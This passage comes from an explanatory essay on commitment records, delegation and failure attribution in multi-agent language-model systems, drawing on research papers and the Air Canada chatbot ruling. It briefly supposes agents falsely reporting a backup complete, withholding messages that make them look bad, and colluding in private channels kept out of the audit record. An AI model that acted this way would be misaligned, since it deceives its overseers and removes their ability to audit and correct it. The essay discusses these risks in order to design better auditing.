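Both agents kept accurate records, yet for five minutes they disagreed about whether the storage agent had broken its promise. An auditor with both records can resolve this if the promise made clear whether the 11:00 deadline applied to the space or to the message. The disagreement is harder to resolve if the migration agent never receives a message, because the storage agent's record shows only that the agent claims to have sent one. A signed receipt from the migration agent would settle this, but a missing receipt doesn't prove that the storage agent never sent the message.

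A central record gives everyone the same order of moves and the same status for each promise. But the agents have to trust its keeper not to delay or omit entries, and work stops if the record fails. The infrastructure can also affect which of two competing moves succeeds, as in the *Peach* example. Separate records don't require trust in a single keeper, but somebody has to collect and reconcile them before an audit, and an agent may withhold messages that make it look bad.

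When the agents belong to different owners, the best arrangement is probably a central record that fixes the order of messages, with each agent keeping signed copies of what it sent and received. The auditor can then check the central record against the copies. If two owners collude to hide a message between their agents, neither the central record nor the copies will contain it.

### What a clean audit leaves open

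If the storage agent had answered the challenge, the migration agent had itself released the promise, and the backup agent had kept quiet about the two failed files, the audit would have found nothing wrong. The backup would still have been incomplete, and the company might have relied on it and wiped the old server. The consistency test flagged the backup agent only because the agent reported the failure. An operator should treat a prompt retraction as a correction, not a fault, so that agents aren't punished for honesty.

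The audit wouldn't show whether the backup agent knew about the failed files when it called the backup complete, because the transcript would be the same whether the agent lied or made an honest mistake. Finding out requires other evidence, such as a record of which files the agent had opened before it spoke.

The backup and storage agents might also have agreed in a private channel to give the space to someone else. If they kept that agreement out of the record, replaying the record would not reveal it. An operator can reduce this risk by restricting the agents to logged channels and comparing their actions with what they said there.

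Finally, the agents may have followed bad rules. If the policy had allowed any agent to release any promise, the backup agent's message at 9:50 would have been a valid release. An audit of the same transcript would then have found that the storage agent broke no promise, even though the migration agent would still have had nowhere to put its spare copy.

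## Assigning responsibility when several parties are bound

An orchestrating agent promises a user a sales report by 17:00, with totals that match the company's sales database. It delegates the writing to a writing agent, which delegates the data check to a checking agent. The writing agent counts March's sales twice, the checking agent approves the table, and the user receives the incorrect report at 16:50. The question "Who is responsible?" can mean four things here.

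| Question | Answer in this case | Does the commitment record give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound? | Depends on the rule for delegation | Yes |
| Who caused the failure? | The writer made the error and the checker missed it | Not by itself |
| Who must explain it? | Each debtor, to its own creditor | Yes, if the protocol attaches this duty to a broken promise |
| Who must make it good? | Whoever promised a refund, or whoever the law holds liable | Only if somebody recorded a promise to compensate |

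The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for his ship's safety, he said a storm was responsible for its loss, and a court held him responsible anyway.

Responsibility also depends on how the promise is worded. If the orchestrator had promised only "a report by 17:00", it would have kept that promise even if it had sent the wrong report on time.

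### Three rules for a delegation chain

If each delegator stays bound, the record contains three promises:

C(orchestrator, user, true, correct report by 17:00)

C(writer, orchestrator, true, correct report by 16:45)

C(checker, writer, true, every error in the table reported by 16:30)

All three debtors have broken their promises. The user complains to the orchestrator, the orchestrator to the writer, and the writer to the checker.

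If delegating a task releases the delegator from its commitment, the writer owes the report directly to the user, and the checker owes the user the data check. The orchestrator owes nothing, so the user has to pursue agents it did not choose. The writer may also avoid responsibility for its original mistake, because if its remaining promise was to write up whatever figures the checker approved, it kept that promise.

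If all three agents are jointly bound, they together owe the user one correct report, and all of them have failed to deliver it. Suppose the promise to the user includes a $90 refund for a wrong report.

| Rule | Who owes the user $90 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Delegators stay bound | The orchestrator | It can claim from the writer, and the writer from the checker, if their promises also include refunds |
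| Delegators are discharged | The writer or the checker, depending on how they divided the work | The orchestrator keeps its fee |
| All are jointly bound | Any of them, for the full amount, if liability is "joint and several" | They have to divide the cost among themselves |

Joint liability protects the user best, especially if one debtor disappears. But the checker could then owe the full $90 for a report it never saw, so a sensible checker might refuse the job.

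The best default is to keep each agent that delegates a commitment bound by it. In contract law, a debtor who delegates generally stays liable unless the creditor agrees to a substitute. In *Programming Agents by Their Social Relationships* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2019), a seller promises to deliver goods to a distant customer. A plane operator promises the seller to carry them most of the way, and a truck operator promises the plane operator to cover the last stretch. If the truck operator fails, all three promises fail in turn. The seller doesn't need to know that the truck operator exists, because each party complains to the one it dealt with.

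Baldoni and colleagues also let only the new debtor carry out a delegation, so nobody can assign a commitment to an agent that hasn't agreed to it. This protects the checker (the new debtor) but not the user (the creditor), so a record should also contain the creditor's consent before it shows that the delegator has been discharged.

*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) builds this default into RCM, a system for language-model agents. An agent that receives a request owes nothing until it accepts. The delegator has to monitor the work, step in if something goes wrong, and check the result against an agreed criterion before closing the commitment. Under this rule, the writer couldn't just forward the checker's approval. The drawback is that checking delegated work thoroughly can take as long as doing it.

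### Who is accountable to whom

Promises are only one source of accountability. *Norms and Organizations* (Singh, 2025) treats a norm as a legitimate expectation that one party has of another within an organisation. Whoever must meet the expectation is accountable to whoever holds it. Singh's four types of norm would apply to the report chain as follows.

| Norm | Example | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|
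| Commitment | The writer will deliver the report | The writer |
| Prohibition | The checker must not pass on sales data | The checker |
| Authorization | The company lets the writer read the database | The company |
| Power | The user lets the orchestrator change the report's scope | The user |

(Singh's own table makes the authorizer accountable for a prohibition. This is probably a slip, since in his example it is the party forwarding medical data that commits the violation.)

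The third row shows why the record must include expectations as well as promises. If the company never gave the writer access to the database, the writer still broke its promise, but the company had already failed to meet an expectation. An auditor who looked only at the writer's promise would miss the company's earlier failure.

A duty to compensate needs its own commitment. In the *Azorus* example, the seller promises to refund the buyer if it breaks its promise to ship.

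*Commitment-Based Negotiation Semantics*, by Sloan and Ajmeri (2022), focuses on the duty to explain. It defines an accountable agent as one that others can expect to explain its actions when asked. Under its protocol, Nala, the debtor of a broken promise has this duty. But none of Nala's nine message types is for requesting or giving an explanation, so the record can show that a debtor owes an explanation but not whether the creditor received it. A builder could add both message types, with a deadline for the reply. Sloan and Ajmeri illustrate Nala with a game and don't measure whether it makes agents more accountable.

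It also seems unfair to hold an agent accountable for something it never had the means to do. Under Baldoni and colleagues' ADOPT protocol (2018), agents are accountable only for goals they have explicitly accepted, and they can state what they need before accepting. The writer could have asked for database access before accepting the task, and the record would show whether the company agreed.

In offices, it is often unclear whether anyone has agreed to anything. A manager who replies "OK" to a message drafted by a language model may be approving it or only acknowledging it. *Traceable Commitments in LLM-Mediated Organizational Work* (Jacucci, 2026) proposes recording the role in which someone acts, the purpose of the exchange, the type of utterance, and an explicit acceptance or refusal. The system would then export a compact record for auditors. The proposal is conceptual, and Jacucci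 leaves a prototype and pilot studies to later work. Explicit acceptance is probably the most useful of these markers because it shows whether "OK" meant approval and adds only one step.

### Many hands, and harm without a broken promise

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

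Suppose the user needs sales figures that are accurate to within 3%. The agent that supplies the data promises an error of at most 2%, and the writer promises that its estimates will add at most another 2%. Both can keep their promises and still overstate sales by about 4% in total (1.02 × 1.02 = 1.0404). If that happens and the orchestrator promised the user 3%, the orchestrator has broken its promise and has to explain why it accepted terms that didn't guarantee that accuracy. If it promised no particular accuracy, no agent has broken a promise, even though the report is too inaccurate for the user.

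Keeping the delegator bound therefore solves part of the problem, because the user can always hold the delegator to the overall result, as long as the delegator promised one.

Agents who share a duty may each leave it to the others. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested a version of this in a simulated supply chain with six steps, each handled by a language-model agent. Some agents read that reporting anomalies was their own duty, and others read that everyone shared it. Arslan predicted that sharing would do more harm as the number of companies running the chain rose from one to six. The experiment used 345,600 requests for each of two models and found no such pattern in either. This is fairly strong evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't show whether sharing a duty does any harm at all.

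Harm can also follow when an agent does exactly what it should. In Singh's example, a paramedic nurse gives a patient in apparent heart failure the recommended dose of nitrates, and the patient dies or suffers complications. The nurse followed the procedure and violated nothing. Singh adds that we might expect more of a cardiologist, who could consider risks that the procedure ignores. A record can reflect this by assigning different promises to different roles, but it can't show that the procedure was good. Whoever wrote a bad procedure should explain it, and for AI agents that is usually the operator.

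Agents can also keep every promise and still get the task wrong, as happened when Zhu and colleagues misled their Minecraft agents about who should do the crafting. The operator then has no breach to punish and needs to find out why the agents agreed to the wrong work.

### The company behind the agent

Every debtor in the report chain is a program that has no money and cannot be sued. A company that designed the chain badly could cite the record to blame the writing agent for breaking its promise. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed using computers as scapegoats among the barriers to accountability, alongside the problem of many hands.

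Air Canada tried something similar in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused.

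Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

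The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the company had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. The award compensated him for a false statement rather than enforcing the chatbot's words as a promise. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't settle what happens when an agent makes an offer that its company never authorized. Still, it is a good argument against the claim that a company can avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot.

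The remedy is for a commitment record to name a person or company behind every agent. Singh's agents already represent such "principals". If the orchestrator, writer and checker all belong to one company, their promises to each other help locate the mistake, but the company answers to the user whichever agent made it. The record may also make blame harder to shift. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and a series of similar breaches by different agents would implicate whoever designed them.

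That defence assumes the company can't edit the record or keep it from the user. Blame can also shift onto a junior employee. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone". If an employee has to accept hundreds of AI-drafted messages a day, Jacucci's acceptance marker could make that employee appear responsible for all of them. The record should therefore also show whether the employee had the authority and time to check what they accepted.

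### Finding the agent and the step at fault

Finding the cause of a failure by hand is slow, so researchers have asked language models to do it. Zhang and colleagues began this work in 2025 with Who&When, a set of failed runs in which people had marked the agent at fault and the decisive step. Arslan reports that their best method found the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

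In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when they simply asked the model. Short runs average 9 steps and long runs average 29.

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
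| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.2 | 12.7 | 46.4 | 0.0 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, though they look like a big improvement since 2025. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 63 short and 28 long runs, about half of Who&When, so a single long run would change a score by 3.6 points. Even the best models miss the step in about half of the short runs and more than 60% of the long ones.

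Smaller models may contain more information than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the classifiers found the right step in 47.6% of short runs. They learned from labelled examples, however, so some of the gain may come from learning which steps annotators tend to choose. Training a model for the task also helps. *AgenTracer* reports that its model with 8 billion parameters beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

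Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because people disagree about the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently labelled 289 failed runs and differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start by writing code. When the study accepted several answers as valid and sampled models repeatedly, the models' answers matched the experts' much better than earlier benchmarks suggested. The paper concludes that the main problem was allowing only one correct label. That explains some of the low scores, but accepting more answers also makes the test easier.

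Investigators assign responsibility better when they have more evidence. The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides complete runs, including each agent's inputs and tool use. Arslan cites gains of up to 76% from showing complete runs instead of only the agents' outputs.

Agents' own accounts can make it harder to find the source of a fault. In Arslan's supply chain, each agent filed a report that could name the step it suspected, and an auditing model then had to find the true source. The table shows how often the auditing model succeeded when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

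| What the auditor read | No agent had named the right step | At least one agent had |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, including suspicions | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without the suspicions | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| The original documents | 60.3% | 76.7% |

Guessing at random among the five possible steps would have scored 20%, so the auditor did far worse than chance when all the agents were wrong. It mostly repeated their accusations. Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were also more accurate without the wrong suspicions. But removing correct suspicions made the original auditor less accurate, so deleting all suspicions isn't clearly right.

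A commitment record can keep an accusation separate from the observations behind it. "The table lists March twice" and "the checker is at fault" should be two claims, each open to challenge. An auditor could then judge the observations before seeing who blamed whom. Arslan didn't test this order, but it would keep the useful suspicions without letting them shape the auditor's first judgement.

### Testing a cause by running it again

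A transcript can show that two things happened together without showing that one caused the other. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators should restore the system to a point during the run, change only the suspected cause, and let the run continue.

In the report chain, if we corrected the writer's table and reran the later steps, the report would come out right. It would also come out right if we left the table wrong but made the checker flag it, assuming the writer then fixed it. Both agents' mistakes were therefore causes. Who&When's definition picks the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome, which is the writer's, but the checker had promised to catch such errors. Even with a perfect test of causation, we would still need the record to determine what each agent owed.

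Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment, ChainSWE, in which coding agents fixed several bugs in turn. The agents solved 58.9% of the bugs when each bug started from a correct version of the software, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes. So an investigator who blamed whichever agent failed last would often blame it for another agent's mistakes.

Reproducing a run exactly is also hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed the differences. The final scores were the same throughout, so checking only the scores would have missed the problem.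 Investigators often can't replay a hosted language model exactly and have to compare many runs instead.

*Who&When Pro* avoids disputes over labels by creating failures with a known cause. It replays the successful beginning of a run, inserts an error at a known step, and keeps the run if it then fails. This produced 12,326 failures, though inserted errors may be easier to spot than those agents make themselves.

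When investigators can't isolate the cause of a failure, they should say so in the record. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for customer-service agents, has a label for failures with several causes or an unknown one. A commitment record needs the same option, or auditors will tend to blame whichever agent broke the most visible promise.

### Whether explicit commitments have helped

Some evidence suggests that explicit commitments help agents do their work. Nguyen and colleagues report that RCM beat other ways of coordinating agents by up to 18.7 points on tasks and 10.2 points on their own "Responsibility" score. The score averages how often agents reported a tool failure, how often they changed course afterwards, how often the change worked, and how much of the task they completed. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) found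 that structured, accountable handoffs made a chain of planner, executor and critic markedly more accurate. Zhu and colleagues report gains mainly in speed and length.

These results don't isolate the effect of recording a promise. RCM also changes how agents delegate, monitor and recover from failures, and a structured handoff gives the next agent better information whether or not anyone is accountable for it. A high Responsibility score means that agents handled failures well, not that an auditor could tell who was to blame.

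Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a commitment record helps investigators assign responsibility. It might well help, because the experts in In and colleagues' study disagreed partly about what the agents should have done, and a recorded promise would often settle that. Researchers could test this with the method behind *Who&When Pro*, by inserting an error into a chain of agents with explicit promises and checking whether auditors identify the agent known to be at fault more often when they can read the promises.
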